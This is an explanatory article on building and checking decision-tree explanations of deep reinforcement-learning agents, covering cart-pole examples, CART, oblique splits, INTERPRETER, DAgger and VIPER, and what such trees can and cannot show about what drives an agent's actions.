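# Tree explanations of deep reinforcement-learning agents: how they are built, how they are checked, and whether they show what drives the agent's actions

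## What a tree explanation of a Q-network is and what it can claim

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and "the agent" means the trained network. The network has thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read a strategy from them. A tree explanation is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, that is fitted to the network's outputs so that people can read the tree instead.

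### Cart-pole and the Q-network

The cart-pole task illustrates the basic terms. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent has to keep it upright using two actions, pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, gives the rules on its *Cart Pole* documentation page. At each step the agent receives a state consisting of four numbers, called features: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle from vertical, and the pole's angular velocity (how fast it is rotating). Every step brings a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in an older version). The return is the total reward in an episode, so a perfect return is 500.

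A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Push towards the side the pole leans to" is a policy, though not necessarily a good one. To compare actions, reinforcement learning uses the Q-value: the total discounted future reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards,

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a push after which the pole never falls is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A push that leaves only ten more rewards is worth about 9.6. When the pole is nearly still, both pushes have almost the same Q-value, because the next push can undo a mistake. When it is tipping fast the two values lie far apart. A state of this second sort, where a wrong action costs much of the future reward, is a critical state.

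Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step, it moves the estimate Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest value. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) trained a DQN with four inputs, two outputs and 38,531 weights on the older version of cart-pole. It earned the full reward of 200 in each of 100 test episodes.

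### Reading a tree and growing one

A decision tree is read from the top by applying each test to the state and following the yes or no branch until you reach a leaf, which gives the action. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) print a cart-pole tree with four leaves that amounts to two rules. If the pole leans and rotates to the same side, the cart goes to that side. If it leans one way and rotates the other, the cart goes to the side the pole is on. They found that four leaves were enough for a nearly perfect return.

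The usual algorithm for growing a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which dates from 1984. It needs a list of states, each labelled with the action the agent chose. Ten invented states are enough for an example. In these states, positive numbers mean "to the right".

| State | Pole angle (degrees) | Angular velocity (degrees per second) | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 10 | left |
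| B | −4 | −20 | left |
| C | −3 | 15 | left |
| D | −2 | 30 | right |
| E | −1 | −5 | left |
| F | 1 | −25 | left |
| G | 2 | −10 | right |
| H | 3 | 20 | right |
| I | 4 | −15 | right |
| J | 5 | 5 | right |

CART looks for the test that leaves the two groups as unmixed as possible. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, the sum over actions of p(1 − p), where p is the share of states in the group with that action. A group with one action scores 0, and an even mix of two, such as the ten states before any split, scores 0.5. The score of a test is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their size. *Decision Trees*, from the manual of the standard software library scikit-learn, describes this measure and the rest of the procedure.

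Six states pass the test "angle ≤ 1.5" (A to F). Five of them are labelled left, so the group's impurity is 2 × 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.278. The four states that fail are all labelled right, so their impurity is 0. The test's score is therefore 0.6 × 0.278 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.167. No other threshold on the angle does better, and the best score for any threshold on angular velocity is 0.375, so CART puts "angle ≤ 1.5" at the top of the tree. It then repeats the search within each group. The group that failed the test needs no further split. In the other group, only D is labelled right, and "angular velocity ≤ 22.5" separates it from the rest. The resulting tree has three leaves and matches the agent on all ten states.

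The labels come from an invented agent that pushes left whenever 10 × angle + angular velocity is below zero, and right otherwise. This form of rule is realistic, since *CDT* (2020), which trains trees that combine features before choosing an action, arrived at one for cart-pole. The three-leaf tree is a different rule that happens to give the same action in the ten labelled states. At an angle of 4 degrees and an angular velocity of −60, the agent's sum is −20, so it pushes left, but the tree pushes right because the angle is above 1.5.

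CART is also greedy, meaning it picks the best test at each node and never revisits that choice, because finding the best tree overall is computationally intractable. According to the scikit-learn documentation, small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree, which is a reason for caution when interpreting which features the tree tests.

### Surrogate trees and tree policies

A surrogate tree is a tree fitted to a trained agent and used to explain it. To build one, researchers run the agent, record each state it visits with the network's output for that state, and use CART to fit a tree to these pairs. Dahlin and colleagues recorded 750 cart-pole episodes and kept equal numbers of left and right pushes, which gave 148,452 labelled states. The label can be the chosen action, as above, or the Q-values themselves. With Q-values, each leaf holds an average value, and the impurity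 is the mean squared distance of the values from that average.

A tree policy is a tree that chooses the agent's actions itself, without a network at run time. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) grows one directly from experience and adds a test only when the expected gain in reward is large enough. The paper contrasts this with explanations and approximations made after the fact. The four-leaf tree of Vos and Verwer is also a tree policy. A tree fitted to a network can be one too, because the label depends on how people use the tree. VIPER, the algorithm in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), fits a tree to a network's actions and then replaces the network with the tree.

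Tree policies and surrogate trees have to be judged differently. A tree policy chooses the actions itself, so it has no other model to be faithful to and only has to perform well. On cart-pole, the trees of Vos and Verwer, limited to 16 leaves, averaged a return of 494, against 306 for their DQNs (with a very wide spread over three training runs). That is a good result for a tree policy, but a surrogate tree that outscored its agent by that much would be a poor explanation, because it must be acting differently from the agent in states that affect the return.

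Researchers have both learned readable policies directly and fitted surrogates to complex models. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods mimic and simplify a complex model. Saulières, who covers many more works, lists 54 that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate. However, 20 of the 54 concern policies split into subtasks, and several of those were meant to improve performance rather than to explain. Trees are the most common surrogate, with 17 works.

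### Where the method came from

Tree extraction is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik grew trees to match neural networks that classified data such as voting records and heart-disease cases. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network to label inputs, and generates new inputs when too few training examples reach a node to choose a good test. They measured both accuracy, which is how often the tree is right, and fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network, right or wrong. With at most 15 tests per tree, fidelity ranged from 86% to 96% across four data sets. The trees were also more accurate than trees grown from the data alone.

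Reinforcement learning already used trees by then, but to learn tasks rather than to explain trained agents. The U-tree, from the mid-1990s, starts by treating all states as one and splits them as experience shows that they differ in value. Uther and Veloso (1998), in *Tree Based Discretization for Continuous State Space Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to continuous features with techniques from regression trees. The two lines of research came together in 2018, when VIPER fitted trees to a deep agent's actions and Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, fitted trees with linear formulas in the leaves to its Q-values. Liu and colleagues also had a continuous U-tree learn cart-pole by itself. It earned an average return of 21, compared with 176 for their DQN and up to 148 for the tree they fitted to the DQN.

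### Four claims

Someone who presents a surrogate tree may be making any of four claims about the agent, and each claim needs a different kind of check.

- Prediction: the tree gives the action that the agent will choose. The check is action agreement, the share of tested states in which the two actions coincide (many papers call this fidelity, after Craven and Shavlik).
- Return: the tree, put in charge, earns what the agent earns. The check is to let it act.
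- Drivers: the features that the tree tests are the ones that drive the agent's actions, meaning that a change in such a feature, with the others held fixed, would change the action. The check is an intervention: change the feature on purpose and watch the agent.
- Computation: the tree describes what happens inside the network on the way from state to action. The check is to look inside.

Papers easily shift between these claims. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) answers "why" questions about an agent by taking the reasons from the decision nodes of a surrogate tree, which is a claim about what drives the agent's actions. Liu and colleagues rank cart-pole's features by how much the tree's tests on each reduce the variance of the Q-values. By this measure, pole angle is about ten times as influential as the pole's angular velocity. They present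 the ranking as knowledge recovered from the network, but they calculate it from the tree alone. Dahlin and colleagues are more careful, and point out that performance alone does not show how far a tree matches or explains the network it came from.

The invented agent, which pushes left when 10 × angle + angular velocity is below zero, shows that none of the first three claims guarantees the next.

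Suppose a tree agrees with the agent in 99% of the states the agent visits, and the remaining 1% are states like the one above, with the pole leaning 4 degrees right and swinging left at 60 degrees per second. In those states the agent pushes left, which slows the swing, but the tree pushes right, which speeds it up. A few such pushes can bring the pole down. Even if the pole stays up, the tree is now in states that the agent never visited, where nobody has measured agreement. So a tree can predict the agent's actions very well and still earn a poor return. Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example, a small environment where one policy differs from the best policy in a single state along its path and earns nothing, while another differs in all but one and earns nearly the maximum.

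A tree that tests only angular velocity could plausibly keep the pole up for all 500 steps, as the invented agent does. In a version of cart-pole where the cart also has to travel right, Bastani and colleagues got a perfect return from a tree with one test and two leaves. Someone reading the angular-velocity tree would conclude that the agent attends to angular velocity. But if angular velocity stays at 10 while the angle moves from 0 to −2, the agent's sum drops from 10 to −10 and its action flips from right to left. The angle therefore drives the agent's action, but the tree doesn't test it. High agreement with the agent's actions, in addition to equal return, would not solve this problem. If the cart's velocity happened to rise and fall with the agent's sum in every visited state, a tree could test cart velocity, match every action, and still be wrong about what drives them.

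Finally, suppose the tree tests both angle and angular velocity, and interventions confirm that both drive the action. Two different networks could still have produced the same tree. One might have a single internal unit that computes the sum of angle and angular velocity, while the other might have hundreds of units, each covering a small patch of states, that together produce the same outputs. A method that uses only outputs will fit the same tree to both, so the tree cannot describe what each network computes internally.

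If a tree agreed with the agent in every possible state, visited or not, it would earn the same return, as Liu and colleagues note, and its action would change under an intervention exactly when the agent's did. In their experiments, they found that approximate agreement does not guarantee this, and a tree small enough to read usually agrees only approximately. Even a tree that agreed perfectly would not show how the network computes its actions. Craven and Shavlik considered it a strength of TREPAN that it treats the network as a black box and so works on any model, but a tree built this way contains no information about the network beyond its outputs.

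## Choosing the features the tree may test

On cart-pole, the network and the tree can use the same four numbers, so nobody has to choose features. Agents that play Atari video games, a standard set of test tasks, usually take the last four frames of the screen as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers. A tree fitted to those numbers could use all of the network's input, but it would contain tests such as "pixel 3,051 is brighter than 0.4". Such a test means nothing to a reader, because the same pixel shows the ball at one moment and the background at the next. Researchers therefore usually give the tree other features. The tree can then test only those features, while the network can still use anything on the screen.

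### Objects, learned features and physical quantities

The most common replacement for pixels is a list of objects. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides a tool that lists each object in a game with its category, position, size and colour. The tool can find the objects by their colours on the screen or, about 50 times faster, read them from the game's 128 bytes of memory. To decode the memory, the researchers tracked the objects on screen while people and programs played, and looked for bytes whose values correlated with the objects' positions. They also changed bytes and watched what moved. Over seven games, the memory method scored 94% on average for finding the same objects as the colour method, compared with 77% for the better of two neural networks built to discover objects.

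A test on these features, such as "the ball is above height 90", is easy to read. But OCAtari leaves out walls and mazes, which it treats as background. It can also list objects that are blinking or hidden behind others, because they remain in the game's memory, so a tree may test the position of a ghost that is missing from the frame the network received. Agents trained on object positions from the last two frames did at least as well as agents trained on pixels on eight games. Positions are therefore enough to play those games well, but an agent trained on pixels may still rely on something else.

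The tree can also test features that a network has learned. If these are the outputs of one of the agent's own layers, they include everything that the later layers use. The drawback is that nobody knows what the features stand for. In *ReShap*, for example, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees to 16 learned features of the screen, and a typical test is "F13 ≤ 0.81".

Physical quantities avoid both problems when the network receives them as input. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, the input is eight numbers that give the craft's position, velocity, angle, angular velocity and whether each leg touches the ground. A tree can test all eight, and each has a plain meaning. But if the agent responds to a relation between features, such as the distance between two objects, a tree that tests each feature separately has no simple way to show it.

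One remedy is to compute the relations in advance. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) turns object lists into features such as distance, speed and the point where two paths cross. A person can then delete the features that a game doesn't need. Colour, for example, is useless in Pong, but in MsPacman it distinguishes the ghosts the player can eat from the dangerous ones.

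### Missing features and duplicates

A missing feature limits what the tree can do. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that if the features omit the oxygen level, the tree cannot base any decision on it, and that the walls of MsPacman's maze raise the same problem. This kind of gap tends to show up as disagreement between the tree and the agent, unless the tree can use another feature in place of the missing one.

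Duplicate features are harder to notice. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball, so their vertical positions have a correlation of 99.9%. A test on either position splits the data almost equally well, and CART picks whichever gives slightly lower impurity in the sample. The Pong program of Kohler and colleagues tests the enemy's position in one of its six conditions (they later replaced it with the ball's position by hand). A reader can't tell from the program alone whether the agent's actions depend on the enemy's position or the ball's.

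Deleting one of the duplicates makes sense when the agent itself trains on the selected features. Concept-bottleneck agents do, so removing the enemy's position forces them to use the ball. With a surrogate tree, removing the enemy's height from the features doesn't change the agent. If the agent relies on the enemy, the new tree won't show it.

Kohler and colleagues also fitted a program to a known rule, which a human expert used for fertilising maize in a simulator. As they describe it, the expert applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program chose the same action as the expert every time, but its first test is whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5, and further tests subtract grain weight and biomass from nitrogen. An agronomist found these features sensible, but they are misleading because the expert's rule, as described, needs only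 the date. The plant's weight can stand in for the date because the plant grows through the season.

### Single-feature and oblique splits

So far, most of the tests have compared one feature with a threshold. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ t.

A single-feature split is the special case of an oblique split in which all weights but one are zero. "Oblique" refers to the angle of the cut. If each feature is an axis, a single-feature split cuts the space at a right angle to one axis, while an oblique split can cut it at any angle. The invented cart-pole agent's rule, 10 × angle + angular velocity < 0, is a single oblique split.

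Consider the rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle" with both heights between 0 and 100. One oblique split expresses it exactly: ball height − paddle height > 0. A tree with single-feature splits has to approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase. It can, for instance, first find out which quarter of the screen the paddle is in and then compare the ball with the middle of that quarter:

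| Paddle height | Move up if the ball is above |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 12.5 |
| 25 to 50 | 37.5 |
| 50 to 75 | 62.5 |
| 75 to 100 | 87.5 |

This takes three tests on the paddle and four on the ball. When the paddle is at 20 and the ball at 15, the tree still moves the paddle up, away from the ball, because the ball is above 12.5. A tree with n bands needs 2n − 1 tests and gives the wrong action for 1/(4n) of all combinations of heights. Seven tests therefore give 93.75% agreement with the rule, and 99% agreement takes 49 tests. Agreement would be lower in play, because an agent that follows the ball keeps the two heights close together, where all the mistakes occur. The staircase also uses the right two features but doesn't show that only their difference matters.

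Good oblique splits, however, are hard to find. According to *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* (Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, 1994), n states with d features allow at most n × d different single-feature splits, and CART can try them all. The number of oblique splits can reach 2ᵈ times the number of ways to choose d states out of n. With 1,000 states and LunarLander's eight features, there are at most 8,000 single-feature splits but up to about 6 × 10²¹ oblique ones. Finding the oblique split with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so practical algorithms look for a good split rather than the best one. Murthy and colleagues also warn that an oblique tree may contain more information in total than a single-feature tree with more leaves, because each oblique test is longer.

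### INTERPRETER: differences between pairs of features

INTERPRETER, a method from Kohler and colleagues, avoids the search problem by allowing only one kind of oblique split, which tests the difference between two features.

The method first masks features that never change. Pong's paddles move only up and down, so their horizontal positions are constant, and a threshold can account for a constant. If the paddle is always at 140, "ball minus paddle ≤ −10" is the same test as "ball ≤ 130". In Seaquest, masking cuts the number of features from 172 to 54. The method then adds the difference of every pair of remaining features as a new feature, which makes 1,431 differences for Seaquest instead of the 14,706 it would have without masking. Because each difference is an ordinary column of data, standard CART can search all the thresholds.

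In each of ten rounds, the researchers collect 10,000 steps of play, label them with the agent's actions and fit a tree with a fixed maximum number of leaves. They keep the tree with the best return. A tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes, so a "16-node" tree has at most eight leaves and seven tests. Finally, INTERPRETER converts the tree into a Python program of nested if-else statements and merges branches that lead to the same action. The Pong program first tests whether the player's height minus the ball's height is at most −0.59 (in normalised units), a kind of test that the staircase could only approximate.

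Kohler and colleagues scored the programs by their return relative to the agent's, not by action agreement.

- Classic control (small tasks such as cart-pole): programs with 16 nodes could already beat the agents, and did so consistently for agents trained with PPO, a method that learns action probabilities. The results for DQNs were poor and erratic, which the paper attributes to DQNs that had not finished learning.
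- Atari: 16 nodes were enough to beat the agent on Asterix, Pong and SpaceInvaders. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat it on six of eight games.
- MuJoCo (simulated robots): the programs matched the agents on HalfCheetah and Swimmer and failed on Walker2d and Hopper.

To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. Without the differences, no tree came close to the agent's return on the Atari games, even with many nodes. This is strong evidence that relations between objects matter in these games, and it fits their plot of a PPO agent's choices in Pong, where some boundaries between actions are slanted and others are straight. Masking also raised the scores a lot, but part of that gain arose because the unmasked version ran out of memory on games with many features and the researchers recorded those runs as random play.

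The failures have different likely causes. In Tennis, no program matched the agent, even with 64 nodes. Kohler and colleagues then fitted two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and chose between them by testing whether the player's height minus the enemy's is positive. The pair beat both the single 32-node program and the 64-node one. Since INTERPRETER already adds differences of this kind as features, the failure in Tennis was probably due more to CART's greedy search than to a lack of features. For Walker2d and Hopper, Kohler and colleagues conclude that some agents are too complex for such programs. The number of features can't be the whole reason, because HalfCheetah has as many as Walker2d and more than Hopper.

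Because INTERPRETER restricts the weights to 1 and −1, it can't express the invented cart-pole rule, which weights the angle by 10, in one test. The difference between two heights is a distance, but the differences between many other pairs of features have no such meaning. For example, the paper's Seaquest program tests a shark's vertical position minus a submarine's earlier horizontal position.

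### Oblique splits with free weights

*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) uses trees in which each test may combine all the features, with any weights. It compares three ways of choosing the states to fit: states from the agent's own episodes, random states from a box around them, and an iterative method. The iterative method starts with 20,000 states from the agent's episodes. Then, ten times, it runs the best tree so far, adds 1,000 of the states that tree reaches, labelled with the agent's actions, and fits new trees. The table gives the smallest depth (the number of tests from top to leaf) at which iterative trees solved each task, out of depths 1 to 10.

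| Task | Features | Return needed | Depth, single-feature | Depth, oblique | Numbers in the oblique tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | −100 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| CartPole | 4 | 475 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | 5 | 840 | over 10 | 7 | 890 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 200 | over 10 | 2 | 31 |
| MountainCar | 2 | −110 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 2 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −170 | 7 | 5 | 156 |

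On CartPole, a tree with a single oblique test achieved the perfect return of 500. On continuous MountainCar, a tree with one test achieved 94.2, against the agent's 93.5. The researchers think trees can beat their agents because a small tree smooths out the agents' needlessly complicated decision regions. This smoothing is a drawback when the tree is meant to be a surrogate for the agent.

These results depended on the iterative method as well as on oblique splits. When fitted to the agent's own episodes, oblique trees were hardly shallower than single-feature trees, and a larger difference appeared only with the iterative method. Oblique trees are also more complex than their depth suggests, since each test in LunarLander contains eight weights and a threshold. The depth-7 tree for CartPole-SwingUp has up to 127 tests on weighted sums of five features, which is too complex for anyone to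 learn much from reading it.

Even one weighted sum can be hard to interpret. The CartPole tree tests whether

4.904x − 0.183v + 19.150θ + 1.520ω ≤ −0.0003,

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The angle has the largest weight, but weights depend on units, so their size is a poor guide to importance. Engelhardt and colleagues instead varied each weight from −100% to 200% of its value and measured the tree's return. The angle did matter most here, and they could set the weight of the cart's velocity to zero without loss. In many other tests, the feature with the largest weight was not the most important one. This analysis concerns the tree's performance, and the network might still respond to the cart's velocity.

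Weighted sums are easier to read when people already use them. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) fits oblique trees whose features are the shares of a bridge's parts in each state of repair. Engineers already combine these shares into a bridge health index, and a threshold on that index works like a familiar maintenance trigger.

For agents with continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, what the leaves contain matters too. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines oblique splits with a linear formula in each leaf and drops features that contribute little. On nine control tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah, its models achieved returns at least as high as those of ordinary single-feature trees, which sometimes fell short of 75% of the agent's return. But Cubist, an older method that also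 puts linear formulas in the leaves but tests one feature at a time, came close to ORCAID on most tasks, although with larger models. This suggests that the formulas account for much of the gain. They are less useful in a tree fitted to a DQN's actions, because a DQN chooses from a fixed list.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained agents: single-feature trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. No type was best on every task. A tree offered the best balance of return and simplicity on Pong, and a small neural network did on LunarLander. The number of features was the strongest predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 features, but none of any type reached the 2,000 points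 that counted as solving Seaquest, which has 180. Only about 400 of the policies were for Atari games, so the Seaquest result rests on a small part of the experiment.

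## Fitting a tree to the actions the agent chooses

The simplest way to fit a tree is to record the states the agent visits and the actions it chooses, then run CART on the pairs. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, and Dahlin and colleagues used it for their cart-pole trees. Its weakness is that the tree is trained only on states the agent visited. When the tree chooses actions itself, its mistakes lead to states outside that training data.

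### How small errors grow

The three-leaf tree for the invented cart-pole agent pushes the wrong way when the pole leans 4 degrees right and swings left at 60 degrees per second. Its ten training states had angular velocities between −25 and 30 degrees per second, so the tree could fit them without a test that handles this case. The wrong push makes the pole swing faster, so the next state is even further from the training data.

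*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a copy errs with probability ε in the states the agent visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average in an episode of T steps. For example, if a tree agrees with the agent in 99.9% of those states, ε is 0.001, and the bound for a 500-step cart-pole episode is 250 mistakes. The tree would average one mistake every two episodes if mistakes didn't affect later steps, and about 107 per episode if the first mistake made every later step a mistake too.

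This is a worst case, and plain copying sometimes works well. Dahlin and colleagues also fitted trees to agents that drive a racing car from screen pixels. With ten recorded episodes for each of three tracks, trees of depth 16 or more earned as much reward as the DQNs. The car always starts at the same point on a track, so an accurate tree probably retraces the recorded laps. However, in a 2025 comparison of about 40,000 small policies, Kohler and colleagues found that copying does worse than methods that let the tree act during training, both for the classic control tasks and for the MuJoCo robots.

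### DAgger: letting the tree act

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as the remedy. It runs the tree and labels each state the tree reaches with the action the agent would have chosen there. In the usual notation, π* is the agent's policy, π̂ᵢ is the tree in round i, D is the growing data set, N is the number of rounds, and βᵢ is the share of steps in round i at which the agent acts instead of the tree.

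1. Start with an empty data set D.
2. In round i, play some episodes. At each step the agent chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the tree π̂ᵢ does.
3. Label every visited state s with the agent's action π*(s), even where the tree chose a different one.
4. Add the labelled states to D.
5. Fit the next tree, π̂ᵢ₊₁, to all of D.
6. After N rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

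Normally β₁ is 1, so the agent plays the whole first round and the first tree is a plain copy. In the simplest version, β is 0 from then on, and Ross and colleagues report that this often works best. Lowering β more gradually can help when the early trees are so bad that they fill D with states no later tree will reach.

In the cart-pole example, the first round produces the ten labelled states and the three-leaf tree. Suppose that in the second round the tree reaches the state described above, with an angle of 4 and an angular velocity of −60. The agent labels it "left", and D now has eleven states. CART again puts "angle ≤ 1.5" at the top and tests "angular velocity ≤ 22.5" when the angle is at most 1.5. For larger angles, it now adds the test "angular velocity ≤ −37.5", which sends the new state to a leaf for pushing left. The four-leaf tree still pushes right at an angle of 2 and an angular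 velocity of −30, where the agent pushes left. If the tree reaches such a state in a later round, the agent's label will correct that error too.

The method needs an agent that can give an action for any state, including states it would never visit itself, so it works with a trained network but not with only a log of the network's past play. Engelhardt and colleagues used an iterative method based on the same idea for their oblique trees. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to fit a surrogate tree to an agent, then derives a description of the agent's behaviour from the tree.

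Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the fitted policies earns a total reward that is at most about uTε below the agent's, plus a constant. Here ε is the average error, over the states collected in all rounds, of the best policy of the chosen type, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the agent chooses every action after it. When the agent can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. When one wrong action can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, u is about as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain copying.

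The proof doesn't strictly cover decision trees. It requires an error measure that is convex in the model's parameters, so that a search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Bastani and colleagues point out that a decision tree's error isn't convex. DAgger is still a sensible procedure to use with CART, but it has no guarantee there.

### VIPER: giving more weight to critical states

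DAgger uses only the agent's actions, but a DQN also supplies Q-values, which show how much each action matters. VIPER uses them to decide which states the tree should get right first. It gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the value of state s when the agent chooses its own action there and carries on as usual, and the minimum is over all actions a. For a DQN, V(s) is simply the highest Q-value in the state, so the weight is the gap between the best and the worst action.

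With M standing for the number of episodes per round, the procedure is:

1. In the first round, let the agent play M episodes. In every later round, let the most recent tree play them.
2. Label the visited states with the agent's actions and add them to D.
3. Draw a new training set D′ from D, picking each state with probability proportional to w(s).
4. Fit a tree to D′ with CART.
5. After N rounds, return the best of the N trees.

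In one cart-pole state, the pole is nearly still and the two pushes have Q-values of 100 and 99.8, so the weight is 0.2. In another, the pole is tipping fast and the values are 100 and 9.6, so the weight is 90.4. The tipping state is 452 times as likely to be drawn. D′ will contain many copies of it, so the unmodified CART algorithm will choose tests that classify it correctly.

VIPER's weighting is useful if the tree will replace the agent. A small tree can't match the agent everywhere, and the weighting moves its errors to states where a wrong action loses little reward. But if the tree is a surrogate, used to predict the agent's next action, it may be wrong more often than a tree fitted without weights, although its errors are less serious.

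### An example with two policies

Bastani and colleagues designed a small environment to show why counting disagreements can mislead. The states form a row numbered from −k to k, and an episode lasts at most T = 3(k + 1) steps. With k = 9, the row runs from −9 to 9 and T is 30. The agent starts at 0 and can move left, right or down. Moving down from state −8 leads to a goal worth 30, while moving down from any other state ends the episode. Reaching state 9 is worth 30 − α, which is 29.5 for α = 0.5. Nothing else earns a reward.

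The expert moves left eight times and then down, for a return of 30. A policy that always moves left follows the expert to −8, then goes left again instead of down and earns nothing. A policy that always moves right disagrees with the expert in every state until it reaches 9.

| Policy | Steps that disagree with the expert | Return | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 in 30 | 0 | 1 |
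| Always right | 29 in 30 | 29.5 | 0.017 |

The disagreement figures are calculated over the full 30 steps, as in the paper. Both policies finish after ten actions, so dividing by ten instead would give disagreement rates of 1 in 10 and 9 in 10. By either count, the policy that agrees far more often receives no reward.

The loss in the last column is V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), the value lost by taking policy π's action in state s. The always-left policy loses 30 at state −8 and nothing elsewhere. The always-right policy loses nothing until state 8, where it gets 29.5 instead of the 30 it would get by turning back. In both cases the losses add up to exactly the missing return, and Bastani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A policy with high action agreement can therefore still fail at the one decision that matters, and examining disagreements in critical states separately can reveal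 that failure.

VIPER has to fix its resampling weights before the tree exists, so it uses the gap to the worst action instead of this loss. In this example, every state from −8 to 8 has an action that ends with nothing, either moving down too early or, at −8, moving left. All 17 states therefore get the same weight of 30, and the resampling would not favour −8. The weights pick out critical states only if the worst action is harmless in most other states, as it is in cart-pole.

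VIPER's theoretical bound improves on DAgger's in a similar way. It omits the factor u because the weighted error already includes the reward lost through wrong actions. The bound is better only if the tree is accurate in critical states.

### Tree sizes

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger by fitting trees to a DQN that plays Atari Pong perfectly. The network used the screen as input, while the trees used the position and motion of the ball and paddle. The researchers varied the maximum tree depth from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each return, which in Pong ranges from −21 to 21.

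| Return reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

At perfect play, the VIPER tree is about a tenth of the size. The VIPER paper says this is likely due to the tree's accuracy in critical states. A return of 20 takes only 127 nodes, so most of the nodes are needed for the last point.

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves, too many for anyone to read as an explanation. But it is small enough for a computer to check formally, which is what Bastani and colleagues wanted. Only the simplest tasks produced trees that a person can understand at a glance, such as the cart-pole tree, which has one test and 3 nodes. The HalfCheetah tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

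### Whether the weighting helps

Later tests have mostly found no advantage from Q-weighting. In the INTERPRETER experiments, Kohler and colleagues fitted trees to the same agents with and without it. On the classic control tasks, both kinds of tree did about equally well, even when measured by VIPER's own weighted error. On Atari Pong, weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes earned similar returns on average.

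They suggest three possible reasons. The agent's Q-values may have been poor or missing. Their trees use differences between features, which may leave less for the weighting to improve. They also limited the number of leaves, while Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. This last difference could affect tree size a lot. A limit on depth lets every branch grow to the full depth, including branches for states where the choice of action makes no difference. With a limit on leaves, CART has to use its tests where they reduce impurity most, with or without weights.

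The comparison has a serious problem because the Atari agents in the INTERPRETER experiments were trained with PPO, which produces no Q-values. For such agents, VIPER replaces Q(s, a) with the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses a. This measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, not how much reward depends on it, and an agent may choose an action with near certainty even when the choice hardly affects reward.

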